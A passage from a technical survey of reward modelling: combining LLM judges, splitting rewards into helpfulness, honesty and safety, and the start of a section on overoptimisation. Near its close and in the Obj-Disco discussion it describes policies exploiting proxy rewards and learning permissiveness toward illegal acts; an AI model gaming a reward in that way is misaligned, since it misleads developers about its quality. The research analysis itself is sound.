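The developer cannot detect the problem from the three correlations, because three unknowns can fit three numbers exactly. With a fourth judge, the developer can check whether $c_{12}c_{34}$, $c_{13}c_{24}$ and $c_{14}c_{23}$ are equal, as they must be if the errors are independent. If $a_4 = 0.7$, each product would be 0.168 with independent errors, but the shared bias toward length doubles $c_{14}c_{23}$ to 0.336. The developer would then know that some errors are correlated, but not whether judges 2 and 3 share a bias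 or judges 1 and 4 do.

### The Dawid-Skene model and weak supervision

The standard model for estimating annotators' error rates comes from a 1979 paper by A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene. It gives each judge a table of the probability of each verdict for each true category. A lenient judge's table might show that it accepts 95 per cent of good replies and 40 per cent of bad ones. A rejection from this judge is strong evidence, because bad replies are 12 times as likely to be rejected as good ones. An acceptance is weaker evidence, since good replies are only 2.4 times as likely to be accepted as bad ones.

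Neither the true categories nor the tables are known, so the model is usually fitted by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between the two:

1. Give each reply a provisional probability of belonging to each category, such as the share of judges who chose it.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional labels. Use them to estimate each category's frequency $\rho_k$ and each judge's table $\pi^{(j)}$.
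3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability that reply $i$ belongs to category $k$, given the verdicts $y_{ij}$:

$$q_i(k) \propto \rho_k \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k,\, y_{ij}}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

For the reply that the 90 per cent judge accepts and the other two reject, the product is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.045 for "acceptable" and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.060 for "unacceptable", so the reply is acceptable with probability 0.43. The next round counts this reply as 0.43 of a correct verdict for judge 1 and 0.57 for each of the others. Swapping the two labels would fit the data equally well. The method chooses between the two fits by starting from the vote shares, which assumes that most judges beat chance.

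Later models changed what the procedure estimates. GLAD (2009) also estimates each item's difficulty, and MACE (2013) estimates how often each annotator answers without regard to the item.

Weak supervision extends the approach from annotators to simple rules. For questions about ibuprofen, a developer might write one rule that rejects replies without the words "blood pressure", another that rejects very short replies, and a prompt for a small language model to judge each reply. Snorkel, a system from 2017, estimates the accuracy of these sources from how often they agree, then combines their votes into a pseudo-label for each reply. The developer then trains an ordinary model on the pseudo-labels, and this model can also score replies that none of the rules cover. A 2020 method by Fu and colleagues estimates accuracies from triplets of sources, much like the calculation above.

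Snorkel can model direct dependencies between particular sources, such as two nearly identical rules. But these methods generally assume that a single hidden quantity, the correct label, explains the remaining agreement. A bias towards longer responses shared by many judges violates this assumption.

### Adding confounders to the model

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats such a preference as a second hidden quantity. Each judge's score can depend on the latent quality $Q$ and on one or more confounders, which are features such as length that affect several judges' scores but aren't part of quality. The method has two versions.

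CARE-SVD is for continuous scores. It starts with the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix, written $\Theta$. Under the model's Gaussian assumption, a zero in this matrix means that two judges' scores are unrelated once the scores of all the others are known. If quality and the confounders were visible and included, most entries between judges would be zero. Leaving them out creates apparent links between many judges, in a pattern that the model can separate:

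$$\Theta = S - L$$

$S$ is sparse, meaning mostly zeros, and contains the direct links between particular judges. $L$ has low rank, so a few patterns across the judges account for all of it, one for each hidden factor. CARE estimates both by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big\lVert \hat\Theta - (S - L)\big\rVert_F^2 + \gamma\big(\lVert S\rVert_1 + \tau \lVert L\rVert_*\big)$$

The first term measures how well $S - L$ fits the data. The penalty $\lVert S\rVert_1$ pushes entries of $S$ to zero, and $\lVert L\rVert_*$ limits the number of patterns in $L$. Each eigenvector of $L$ lists how strongly every judge is tied to one factor. CARE treats the strongest factor as quality and weights the judges accordingly. A refinement subtracts the other factors' weights.

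Pairwise data alone cannot separate the factors because rotating them gives the same $L$. Overall preferences cannot reveal separate scores for helpfulness and honesty for the same reason. CARE-SVD separates the factors by assuming that they differ in strength and that their lists of links are perpendicular. Two lists of positive numbers can't be perpendicular, so the second assumption fails if every judge rewards both quality and length. Zhao and colleagues prove that small violations cause only small errors when the factors clearly differ in strength.

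CARE-Tensor is for cases where quality and the confounder are each yes-or-no, which gives four states, such as "good and long". It uses $S$ to sort the judges into three groups with no direct links between them. It then averages the products of scores from one judge in each group:

$$\text{average of } J_1 J_2 J_3 \;=\; \sum_{s=1}^{4} p_s\, m_{1,s}\, m_{2,s}\, m_{3,s}$$

Here $J_g$ is the score from the judge in group $g$, $p_s$ is the share of replies in state $s$, and $m_{g,s}$ is that judge's average score in that state. Repeating this for every choice of judges fills a three-way table. Under fairly mild conditions, such a table has only one decomposition of this form, whereas a pairwise table has many. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a reply is good.

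The judges have to be grouped correctly. In a simulation with 12 judges, groups based on the estimated links reduced the error more than tenfold compared with random groups. The decomposition also doesn't identify which two of the four states are good. Without labelled examples, CARE-Tensor picks the two that score highest on the strongest factor in $L$, so it depends on the same rule as CARE-SVD.

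### Is the strongest shared factor quality?

Zhao and colleagues tested the rule on six datasets with reference scores, using each recovered factor in turn as the measure of quality. The strongest factor had the lowest error on all six, though on two of them it was the only factor recovered. On Yelp reviews, its average error was 0.69 stars, compared with 0.96 for the next best factor.

Another test combined ten language-model judges with two human annotators and two simple programs that responded to length or particular words. The length program had a loading (strength of connection) of 0.74 on the second factor and only 0.10 on the first, as it should. The only language model strongly tied to the second factor was a small Gemma model. This is a favourable case for the rule, since few judges shared the bias. The two humans had loadings of about 0.34 on the "quality" factor, lower than five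 of the language models. A high loading therefore shows agreement with the panel, which may differ from agreement with people.

The rule can fail completely when every judge shares the bias. Suppose each judge's score has a correlation of 0.5 with quality and 0.6 with length, and that quality and length are unrelated. Every pair of judges then has a correlation of

$$0.5^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.61$$

A single factor with a loading of 0.78 for every judge reproduces these correlations exactly, so there is no second factor to find. The factor is a blend that correlates at 0.64 with quality and 0.77 with length. It also passes the four-judge check, and adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't help. If length affected some judges' scores more than others', CARE might find two factors, but it could still identify the length factor as quality because length is stronger.

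One of the paper's simulations shows this second problem. As the confounder grew stronger, it came to dominate the pairwise correlations, and CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but the experimenters had given it the correct grouping and used a small labelled sample to identify the good states.

Zhao and colleagues suggest two alternatives to the rule: using a small anchor set with human ratings, or preferring factors that affect the judges evenly. The second would make no difference when all the judges favour longer replies. Fluency could cause the same problem with the ibuprofen question. Judges that haven't learned that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure may all favour the fluent but wrong reply C, and their agreement would make them look reliable.

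### How CARE performed

The main experiments used 11 to 20 small open models as judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 12 public datasets. On the six datasets with numerical scores, CARE-SVD had a lower average error than majority voting, plain averaging and two weak-supervision methods. The largest reduction the paper reports is 26.8 per cent, compared with majority voting on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated assistant replies. Plain averaging did better than majority voting there, and CARE's error was 9.2 per cent lower than that of averaging. Across the six datasets, the reduction compared with averaging ranged from 5 to 33 per cent.

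Results on the other six datasets, which involve toxicity labels or preferences between two texts, depended on the version. The table gives accuracy.

| Dataset | Plain average | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.0% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better reply | 72.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer reply | 71.7% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
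| Stanford Human Preferences | 63.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summary preferences | 68.3% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-SVD did worse than plain averaging on three of the six datasets, and on Stanford Human Preferences it was close to chance. CARE-Tensor beat averaging on all six, although MACE did slightly better on the PKU safety data, at 73.5 per cent. Zhao and colleagues report that CARE was best on five of the six, but they count whichever version did better on each dataset, a choice that a developer without labels could not make reliably. They also chose the method's settings by performance on 15 per cent of each dataset, which would require trusted scores, so the results are not entirely label-free.

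Many judges wrongly accept replies with no real content, such as a punctuation mark or the words "Thought process:". In a test of six types of these replies, majority voting accepted between 44 and 67 per cent, depending on the type. CARE-Tensor accepted none of two types, but still accepted 37 to 50 per cent of the others.

### Estimating reliability from a few dozen items

Even with independent errors, estimating accuracy from agreement takes a reasonable amount of data. With 50 replies, a correlation of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.13. In the three-judge example, measuring $c_{23}$ as 0.43 would lower the best judge's estimated accuracy from 90 to 83 per cent, and measuring it as 0.17 would give an impossible $a_1^2$ of 1.13.

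The Dawid-Skene model has many more numbers to estimate. On a five-point scale, each judge's table has 25 cells. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, calculates that with 50 items and five judges, 86 per cent of the cells have fewer than five observations. The proposed alternative, also called AGORA, describes each judge with five numbers. It uses the graded-response model, originally a method for analysing test scores:

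$$P(Y_{ij} \ge k \mid \theta_i) = \sigma\big(\alpha_j \theta_i - \beta_{j,k}\big)$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is judge $j$'s mark for item $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the item's latent quality. The thresholds $\beta_{j,k}$ measure how strict the judge is at each mark, and $\alpha_j$ measures how sharply its marks change with quality. If $\beta_{j,k}$ is 0 and $\alpha_j$ is 2, the chance of a mark of at least $k$ rises from 12 per cent at $\theta = -1$ to 88 per cent at $\theta = 1$. With $\alpha_j = 0.2$, it rises only from 45 to 55 per cent.

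A judge's influence on the final score is roughly proportional to $\alpha_j^2$, so the first judge counts about 100 times as much as the second. AGORA fits the model by a form of expectation-maximisation, with a prior that shrinks $\alpha_j$ towards zero for judges whose marks seem uninformative. It resolves the sign ambiguity by assuming that every $\alpha_j$ is positive.

Ahn tested AGORA on summaries (SummEval), dialogue replies (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22), with five judges of very different quality. The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings, using either 50 items or the full set. CARE ran on its default settings, without tuning on labels.

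| Method | SummEval, 50 | SummEval, 1,600 | Topical-Chat, 50 | Topical-Chat, 360 | WMT22, 50 | WMT22, 19,725 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.526 | 0.521 | 0.668 | 0.672 | 0.402 | 0.416 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.529 | 0.555 | 0.678 | 0.695 | 0.399 | 0.423 |
| CARE | 0.534 | 0.544 | 0.662 | 0.688 | 0.405 | 0.418 |
| AGORA | 0.550 | 0.556 | 0.696 | 0.705 | 0.409 | 0.426 |

Dawid-Skene nearly matched AGORA on the full SummEval set, but with 50 items it lost most of its advantage over the average. Untuned CARE did worse than the average on 50 Topical-Chat items.

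AGORA's gains were smaller with other panels. Across 30 random panels of five judges and 50 items, it beat plain averaging by only 0.008 on SummEval and 0.003 on Topical-Chat, and tied on WMT22. The main panel had an unusually wide mix of good and bad judges, so weighting could help more. Ahn proposes identifying such panels without labels by calculating each judge's average correlation with the others, then dividing the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. In 60 random panels, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.73 with AGORA's gain over averaging on SummEval and 0.61 on Topical-Chat.

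When Ahn added as many as eight judges that gave random scores, the plain average's correlation on SummEval fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. Random judges are easier to detect than judges that share a bias, because they don't agree with the other judges. AGORA has no term for a confounder, so judges that share a bias would look informative. Ahn leaves dependence between judges to future work.

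A single strong judge can also rival a panel. Gemma-4-31B, which was not in the main panel, had a correlation of 0.566 on SummEval alone, slightly higher than AGORA's 0.556 with five judges. A panel of the five best judges beat it by 0.015 to 0.046 across the benchmarks and set sizes, but selecting those five required human ratings.

### What a few labels can add

Labelling an anchor set of 100 replies gives a direct measure of each judge's accuracy. The standard error is about 3 percentage points for a judge that is 90 per cent accurate and 4 points for one that is 75 per cent accurate. That would usually be precise enough to correct the ranking that the judges' shared bias towards longer replies reversed.

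With labels, even a judge that is usually wrong can be useful. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) gives each verdict a weight of $\log\frac{c+1}{n-c+1}$, where the judge was right on $c$ of $n$ labelled pairs. A judge that was right on 70 of 100 pairs gets 0.83, one with 50 right gets 0, and one with 30 right gets −0.83, so its vote counts for the opposite answer. Li proves that adding a judge can't worsen the best possible predictions when its relationship to the truth is known exactly, since a predictor can always ignore it, but adding a judge can worsen predictions when the weights are estimated.

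Li compared using every judge with keeping only the most accurate. The table covers JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers. It reports log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Always giving 50 per cent scores 0.693. Calibration here means adjusting the panel's final probabilities to match how often it is right.

| Panel | Accuracy before calibration | Log loss before calibration | Log loss after calibration |
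|---|---|---|---|
| All 38 judges | 73.9% | 1.224 | 0.016 |
| Top 5 | 79.3% | 0.589 | 0.019 |
| Top 3 | 80.3% | 0.501 | 0.019 |

Before calibration, the full panel was 74 per cent accurate, but its log loss was worse than a coin toss's. Adding up the weights as though the judges were independent counts their shared mistakes many times and makes the panel far too confident. After calibration, the full panel had the lowest loss. On RewardBench 2, with 174 reward models as judges, the full panel's loss was 0.006, against 0.013 for the top five. Li concludes that developers should calibrate all their judges and not discard any merely for low accuracy.

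The calibrated losses are surprisingly low. Each wrong verdict has a loss of at least 0.693, so an average loss of 0.016 means that at most 2.3 per cent of pairs can be wrong. The calibration passes a single score for each pair through a curve with three parameters, which could correct a panel that is wrong on 26 per cent of pairs only if nearly all the errors were in the same direction. Alternatively, the right answer may have had the same code in almost every pair, so the curve could learn to give that answer regardless of the votes. A more flexible method of combining the judges reached 0.001 on all four benchmarks, the lowest loss that the experiment's limits on probabilities allowed. Li attributes this to memorising the labelled pairs, but memorising would not normally produce perfect predictions on new ones. The comparison therefore needs independent confirmation.

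Temperature scaling gives a more cautious estimate of what labels can add. It divides the panel's log-odds by one constant and treats both answers alike, so it couldn't exploit such a coding. With the judges' weights already set, 20 labelled pairs reduced the full panel's loss on JudgeBench from 1.23 to 0.57, and 150 pairs reduced it to 0.55. Both losses are still higher than the 0.50 that the top three judges achieved without calibration. On this evidence, a few labels can correct a panel's overconfidence, but it's unclear whether its weak judges are worth keeping.

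The labelled pairs also need to resemble the ones the panel will judge. Li found that calibration carried over well from hard pairs to easy ones, but only partly from easy pairs to hard ones. Li recommends drawing the labelled sample from the full range of difficulty.

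## Separate scores for helpfulness, honesty and safety

If a panel of judges returns a single number, a developer can't tell whether a reply lost points for being unhelpful or untrue. Separate scores would show this, and the developer could also change the balance between qualities without retraining the whole reward model. But nobody observes the separate scores, and overall preferences alone can't determine them, so every method needs some other source of information to define what each score means.

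### Rating each attribute

The most direct approach is to ask for a separate score on each attribute. For HelpSteer, a 2023 dataset from Nvidia, people scored responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. UltraFeedback, also from 2023, contains four responses to each instruction, which GPT-4 scored for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. HelpSteer has no honesty score, and its closest attribute is correctness, which differs from honesty because a wrong response can still be honest about its uncertainty.

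Developers can use these marks to train a reward model with one output per attribute. ArmoRM, an open reward model from 2024 based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, has 19 outputs. The language model converts the prompt and response into a vector $h(x, y)$ of 4,096 numbers, and each output is a weighted sum of them, fitted to ratings. A small gating network reads only the prompt and decides how much each output counts:

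$$\hat r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\; v_k^\top h(x, y)$$

Here $v_k$ contains the fitted weights for output $k$, and $g_k(x)$ is that output's importance for prompt $x$. The developers trained the gating network on overall preferences, so correctness can count for more in a medical question than in a request for a poem.

The scores are named after the headings on the rating form. ArmoRM has a "correctness" output because raters marked replies under that heading. If the output predicts new marks well, it has learned how the raters mark, but they may not have judged correctness accurately. A better test would use pairs of replies that differ mainly in correctness, with an expert such as a pharmacist confirming which reply is right.

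### The halo effect

Raters who like a response tend to mark it up on everything. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920. A simple model makes each recorded mark a mixture of the true mark $s_k$ and the rater's overall impression, which is taken here to be the equal-weight total $r^*$:

$$m_k = (1 - a)\, s_k + a\, r^*$$

The table applies this to the four ibuprofen replies. Each cell gives the helpfulness mark followed by the honesty mark.

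| Reply | True marks | Recorded, $a = 0.5$ | Recorded, $a = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful and full | 8, 9 | 8.25, 8.75 | 8.4, 8.6 |
| B: terse and correct | 5, 9 | 6, 8 | 6.6, 7.4 |
| C: fluent and wrong | 9, 2 | 7.25, 3.75 | 6.2, 4.8 |
| D: a refusal | 1, 9 | 3, 7 | 4.2, 5.8 |
| Correlation between the marks | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.72 |

The true marks are negatively correlated, but a strong halo effect makes them look like two measures of the same thing. The equal-weight totals stay the same, so the distortion would not be visible in overall preferences.

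In 2026, a single researcher informally audited ArmoRM by measuring the correlations between its 19 outputs on 1,600 responses from HH-RLHF. The rank correlation was 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness and 0.773 between complexity and verbosity. Of the 171 pairs of outputs, 25 had a correlation above 0.7, and the outputs fell into roughly five groups.

These correlations don't prove that the raters showed a halo effect, because wrong advice is usually less helpful and longer answers are often more complex. The researcher also found that the weight vectors $v_k$ were nearly perpendicular, and that their overlap explained only 28 per cent of the variation in the correlations. The rest may come from $h(x, y)$, if the features that different outputs use tend to occur together in text.

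### Testing ArmoRM's labels

The same researcher checked whether each output was higher for the response that people had preferred or rated higher. One test used 800 pairs from HH-RLHF. Two more used HelpSteer2, a later Nvidia dataset with the same five attributes as HelpSteer. The "targeted" test used only pairs that differed by at least 2 points on one attribute and by no more than 1 on the others. The table gives the accuracy of the five outputs that match HelpSteer2's attributes.

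| Output | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2, overall quality | HelpSteer2, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

The verbosity output clearly tracks verbosity, and the complexity output probably tracks complexity, though the evidence for that comes from only 35 pairs. The evidence for the other three is weaker. On the 200 pairs that targeted helpfulness, several other outputs did slightly better than the helpfulness output, including one labelled safety, which scored 71 per cent. With so few pairs, a 4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

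The poor results on HH-RLHF don't show that the labels are wrong, because the researcher pooled pairs judged for helpfulness with pairs judged for harmlessness. In the harmlessness pairs, annotators often choose the less helpful reply, so an accurate helpfulness output could score below 50 per cent.

The researcher counted only one of the 19 outputs as valid on HH-RLHF, compared with 17 on RewardBench and 18 on the overall HelpSteer2 pairs. The count of 18 is unreliable, because valid outputs were supposed to be at least 65 per cent accurate and four of the five in the table fall short of that on the overall HelpSteer2 pairs. The broader conclusion, that the same labels can look valid or invalid depending on the choice of test data, is better supported.

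HelpSteer2 is also not a fully independent test, because ArmoRM learned its five HelpSteer outputs from the original HelpSteer ratings. If both groups of raters had the same halo effect, ArmoRM's outputs and the HelpSteer2 ratings would share that error. The audit also uses names such as "engagement" and "relevance" that don't appear in ArmoRM's published list of outputs, so some of the outputs may be mislabelled. This uncertainty affects the most interesting safety result, in which the output labelled safety scored the right response higher in 87 per cent of RewardBench's pairs about dangerous requests and 95 per cent of those about offensive ones.

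### Probing a reward model for each dimension

Most reward models output a single score, but they may still represent several qualities internally. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing Preference Representations*, using a benchmark called MRMBench, presented at AAAI. They froze each reward model, took the vector from which it computes its score, and trained a small classifier to predict an attribute from that vector. The labels for five attributes came from HelpSteer, and those for harmlessness came from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Each classifier was trained on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 responses and tested on about 1,000.

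The table gives accuracy on the easier version, which has two classes per attribute. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the highest average of the reward models listed.

| Attribute | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct baseline | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4% | 90.9% | 54.5% |
| Helpfulness | 66.3% | 71.1% | 71.7% |
| Correctness | 69.4% | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| Coherence | 67.0% | 69.9% | 72.5% |
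| Complexity | 89.1% | 91.1% | 90.9% |
| Verbosity | 79.1% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Average | 75.2% | 79.6% | 74.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences but have difficulty representing all their dimensions at once. GPM's average fell to 67.0 per cent on the harder version, which has three classes per attribute.

The scores in the last column raise a doubt about this conclusion. UltraRM-13B, a much larger and unrelated reward model, has almost exactly the same six scores as RM-Gemma-2B, though in a different order. Most likely, both classifiers gave the most common label every time. If so, that strategy would score 74.5 per cent on correctness, more than the best model's 72.6, and only the harmlessness results would clearly show that a reward model had captured anything. The comparison with the baseline is also hard to interpret because, according to the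 paper, the baselines were themselves trained as reward models.

Another experiment supports the benchmark. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models, using two base models and between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs, then trained a policy with each. The reward models' accuracy on the harder version of the benchmark correlated above 0.8 with the policies' win rates on every dimension. However, more training data could have improved both accuracy and win rates without any direct link between them.

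A successful probe shows that the vector contains information about harmlessness, but the reward model's final score may not depend on it. To study which dimensions affect the score, Wang and colleagues measured how close a response's vector lies to clusters of labelled examples. A reply about making a pipe bomb lay near the harmlessness clusters. Like a successful probe, this doesn't show that harmlessness affected the score, only that the reply resembled those examples. But using the distances to filter training samples improved the policy. It won 62.5 per cent of comparisons when the researchers left out samples far from every cluster, against about 57 per cent with ordinary training and 54.3 per cent when they dropped the same number of samples at random.

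### Principal components of preferences

Attribute ratings are expensive, so some researchers look for dimensions in overall preferences. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, call their method Decomposed Reward Models. For each of 550,000 comparisons, they subtract the rejected response's vector from the preferred one's:

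$$z_i = h(x_i, y_i^{w}) - h(x_i, y_i^{l})$$

PCA then finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the differences vary along them. Each direction becomes a separate reward, which scores a response by the position of the response's vector along that direction.

These directions mainly describe how pairs of responses differ, and depend little on which response the annotators preferred. PCA centres the differences on zero and finds the directions from the average of $z_i z_i^\top$. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses changes $z_i$ to $-z_i$ but leaves the product the same, so the annotators' choices affect the directions only through the centring.

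Suppose the vector for each ibuprofen reply contained just its true helpfulness and honesty marks. Taking every pair of replies in both orders, the two principal directions are:

$$(0.72,\, -0.69) \quad\text{and}\quad (0.69,\, 0.72)$$

The direction with the most variation is roughly helpfulness minus honesty, and it ranks the fluent but wrong reply C first. The other direction is close to the equal-weight total. Neither direction matches helpfulness or honesty alone, although the vectors contained only those two qualities.

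Luo and colleagues also offer a mathematical link between PCA and the Bradley-Terry loss. They approximate $1 - \sigma(t)$ near zero as $\tfrac12 + ct$ and conclude that the best reward direction $w$ satisfies $\Sigma w = (2\lambda/c)\,w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive penalty. But $c$ is $-\tfrac14$, so $2\lambda/c$ is negative. A covariance matrix can't have a negative eigenvalue, so the only solution is $w = 0$. The case for the method therefore depends on its experiments.

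The 100 directions with the most variation were tested on pairs from a benchmark of personal preferences. The table shows accuracy using vectors from a reward model based on Gemma-2B.

| Attribute | Ordinary single reward | Best of 100 directions | Number of the best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 9 and 26 |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 12 |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 12 |
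| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 34 |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 9 |

Picking the best of 100 directions on the test pairs inflates these results. If all 100 performed at chance, the best would typically score about 64 per cent on about 80 pairs. Most of the scores are well above that, so the directions do contain useful information. However, their names come from the test categories, and direction 9 could be called either "humour" or "user-friendliness". Testing it on new pairs that differ only in humour, and on others that differ only in user-friendliness, would help show which name fits. Luo and colleagues did not inspect each direction by hand.

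The method works better for adapting to a user. With five labelled pairs per attribute to set the weights on the 100 directions, average accuracy rose to 90.0 per cent, compared with 71.4 for the single reward. But 100 random directions, weighted the same way, reached 84.8 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from having many directions and a few labels for each attribute, and a smaller part came from PCA.

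### Treating weights and features as hidden variables

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, build the separate parts into the reward model itself. Their method, Variational Reward Modeling, assumes that people first decide which objectives matter for a prompt, then judge features such as coherence and relevance. One part of the network reads the prompt and produces a probability distribution over weights $w$, which are positive and add up to 1. Another reads the prompt and response and produces a distribution over features $z$. A final part turns a sample of each into a reward. Training maximises

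$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(w, z^+) - r(w, z^-)\big)\big] - \mathrm{KL}_w - \mathrm{KL}_{z^+} - \mathrm{KL}_{z^-}$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ belong to the preferred and rejected responses. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective, and the KL terms penalise each distribution for moving away from a simple default.

VRM links the weights in this formula to named attributes, such as honesty, only through an extra loss that uses GPT-4's attribute marks in UltraFeedback. The loss standardises the preferred response's marks and uses a softmax to convert them into target weights that are positive and add up to 1. If a response's honesty mark is one standard deviation above average and its other three marks are average, the target weights are about 0.475 for honesty and 0.175 for each of the others.

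This target uses how honest a response is as a measure of how much honesty mattered to the annotator's choice. An annotator might choose between two equally honest replies based entirely on helpfulness, and the target could still give honesty the largest weight. A direct test would compare the learned weights with what annotators say decided their choices, or check whether the weights change sensibly between a medical question and a request for fiction.

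VRM was more accurate than an ordinary reward model, scoring 92.4 per cent compared with 89.0 on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, and 85.4 compared with 76.7 on RewardBench's safety questions. Policies trained with it usually did better too. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 39.8 to 50.4 per cent with one Qwen model, but fell from 55.3 to 52.0 with another.

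Accuracy barely changed when Liu and colleagues removed the loss used to name the factors. They take this as a sign that the model can discover useful factors by itself. It also means high accuracy is not evidence that the factors are named correctly.

### Describing a trained reward in words

A developer may already have a reward model and want to know what it rewards. Obj-Disco, which Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, introduced, describes a reward as a short weighted list of objectives in plain English. It uses checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at intervals while it trains on that reward:

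1. Sample 100 prompts and find the 25 on which the current list predicts the reward worst. At the start, the list is empty.
2. Show a language model how the policy's responses to these prompts changed from one checkpoint to the next, and ask it to propose objectives that describe the change.
3. Have a judge score the responses on each proposed objective. Choose the objective that most reduces the prediction error when added to the list.
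4. Check that other judges give similar scores from the description alone, and that the average score follows a simple trend across checkpoints. Add the objective if it passes both checks.
5. Repeat until the list reaches the chosen length, then fit the weights by linear regression.

The names here come from the language model that proposes the objectives. To test the list, Chen and colleagues train a new policy on it and measure how much of the original reward $R$ that policy earns:

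$$\text{Model-Fit} = \frac{\text{average } R \text{ of the policy trained on the list}}{\text{average } R \text{ of the policy trained on } R}$$

One set of experiments tested Obj-Disco on a reward that the researchers had built from three objectives of their own, so the right answer was known. Obj-Disco consistently achieved a Model-Fit above 90 per cent, both in these experiments and with several open reward models.

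A list can achieve a high Model-Fit without naming any of the true objectives. Suppose the true reward is the equally weighted sum of helpfulness and honesty, and the list contains only "thoroughness". A policy trained on thoroughness might always write reply A and achieve a Model-Fit of 100 per cent. Even a policy that chose among the four ibuprofen replies at random would have a Model-Fit of 76 per cent, because it would average 6.5 against A's 8.5.

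The results were more modest in tests with people. Participants saw a response from the original policy and chose the most similar of four responses, each from another model. They chose the Obj-Disco policy's response 35.6 per cent of the time, compared with 27.1 per cent for a policy trained on objectives that a language model proposed in a single attempt. In another test, participants saw examples selected to illustrate an objective and tried to identify it from four options. They succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. The descriptions contain some information, but people often couldn't match them to the behaviour.

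Obj-Disco may be most useful for finding objectives that nobody intended. Chen and colleagues trained a policy with a reward model for helpfulness, using prompts from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. In one resulting list of objectives, specific practical advice had a weight of 0.35, length had 0.27 and being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts had 0.08. Obj-Disco found an objective that a judge flagged as misaligned in 58.8 per cent of 34 runs. The single-attempt method never did. Choosing from a fixed list of 15 objectives did so in 44.1 per cent of runs, but this works only if the right objective is already on the list.

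### Choosing the weights

Even when the separate scores are accurate, a developer still has to decide how much each should count. They can set the weights by hand or, as ArmoRM does, fit them to annotators' overall preferences. Fitted weights reflect the annotators' mistakes, so if annotators miss the error in C, the weight on helpfulness will rise.

Correlated scores also make fitted weights hard to interpret. In an ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.943 between two scores roughly triples the uncertainty in each one's weight. Moving weight from helpfulness to correctness would barely change predictions for typical replies, but it would greatly change the prediction for an unusual reply like C, which is helpful in tone but wrong in substance.

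The weights may also depend on which replies people are comparing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats the weights as a function of the prompt and both replies. This is plausible, since a refusal in the pair may make people think harder about safety. But it can also produce a cycle of preferences, which no single score per reply can reproduce. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.8 when people compare B with C, and 0.4 when the refusal D is in the pair. Then C beats B by 7.6 to 5.8, B beats D by 7.4 to 5.8, and D beats C by 5.8 to 4.8.

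Even with fixed weights, two replies that differ in an important way can get the same total. At a helpfulness weight of 7/11, B, the terse correct reply, and C, the fluent wrong one, both score 6.45, so best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning would treat them as equally good. A developer with separate scores could set a minimum of 5 for honesty, which would exclude C whatever the weights. But this works only if the honesty score is accurate. If a rater was impressed by C's fluency, rating it 9 out of 10, and that impression made up half of the honesty score, the score would rise from 2 to 5.5 and C would pass.

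## Using a reward model in place of the true reward

A reward model can stand in for the true reward in both optimization and evaluation. Developers train a policy to score well on it or use it to pick the best of several samples. Researchers also use its scores to judge whether some other method worked, as when Wen and colleagues used a reward model to grade the assistant they had trained on ICM labels. Errors in the reward model teach the policy bad habits during training, and during evaluation they can keep researchers from noticing those habits.

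Overoptimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. When confidence rewards collapsed on maths problems, researchers could detect this pattern using an answer key. Open-ended replies have no answer key, so researchers have studied overoptimisation by optimising against one reward model and using another in place of the true reward.

### The gold-model experiment

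Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced human annotators with a reward model:

1. Use the gold model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, as the source of true scores.
2. Have a policy write pairs of replies, and mark the one with the higher gold score as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, with 10 per cent held back for testing.
3. Train proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the other comparisons.
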